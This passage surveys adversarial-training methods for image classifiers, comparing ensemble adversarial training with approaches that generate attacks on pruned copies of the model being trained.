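A developer can also generate attacks on separate models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) alternates between attacks computed on the model being trained and attacks computed on fixed, pretrained models, whose gradients the developer can compute in advance. This made classifiers more robust to attacks transferred from other models, but more vulnerable to one-step attacks computed on the classifiers themselves. A pruned copy's weaknesses should be closer to those of the model being trained, because the copy shares most of that model's weights and includes the current correction.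 *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that pruned image classifiers and their full versions respond similarly to attacks made on another network, but it did not test whether attacks made on a pruned model work on the full one.

If the pruned network is the one being trained, the attack doesn't need to transfer to the full model. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) extracts a smaller network from a pretrained model and reports training 7 to 13 times as fast as standard adversarial training. There too, robustness fell sharply when too much of the network was pruned.
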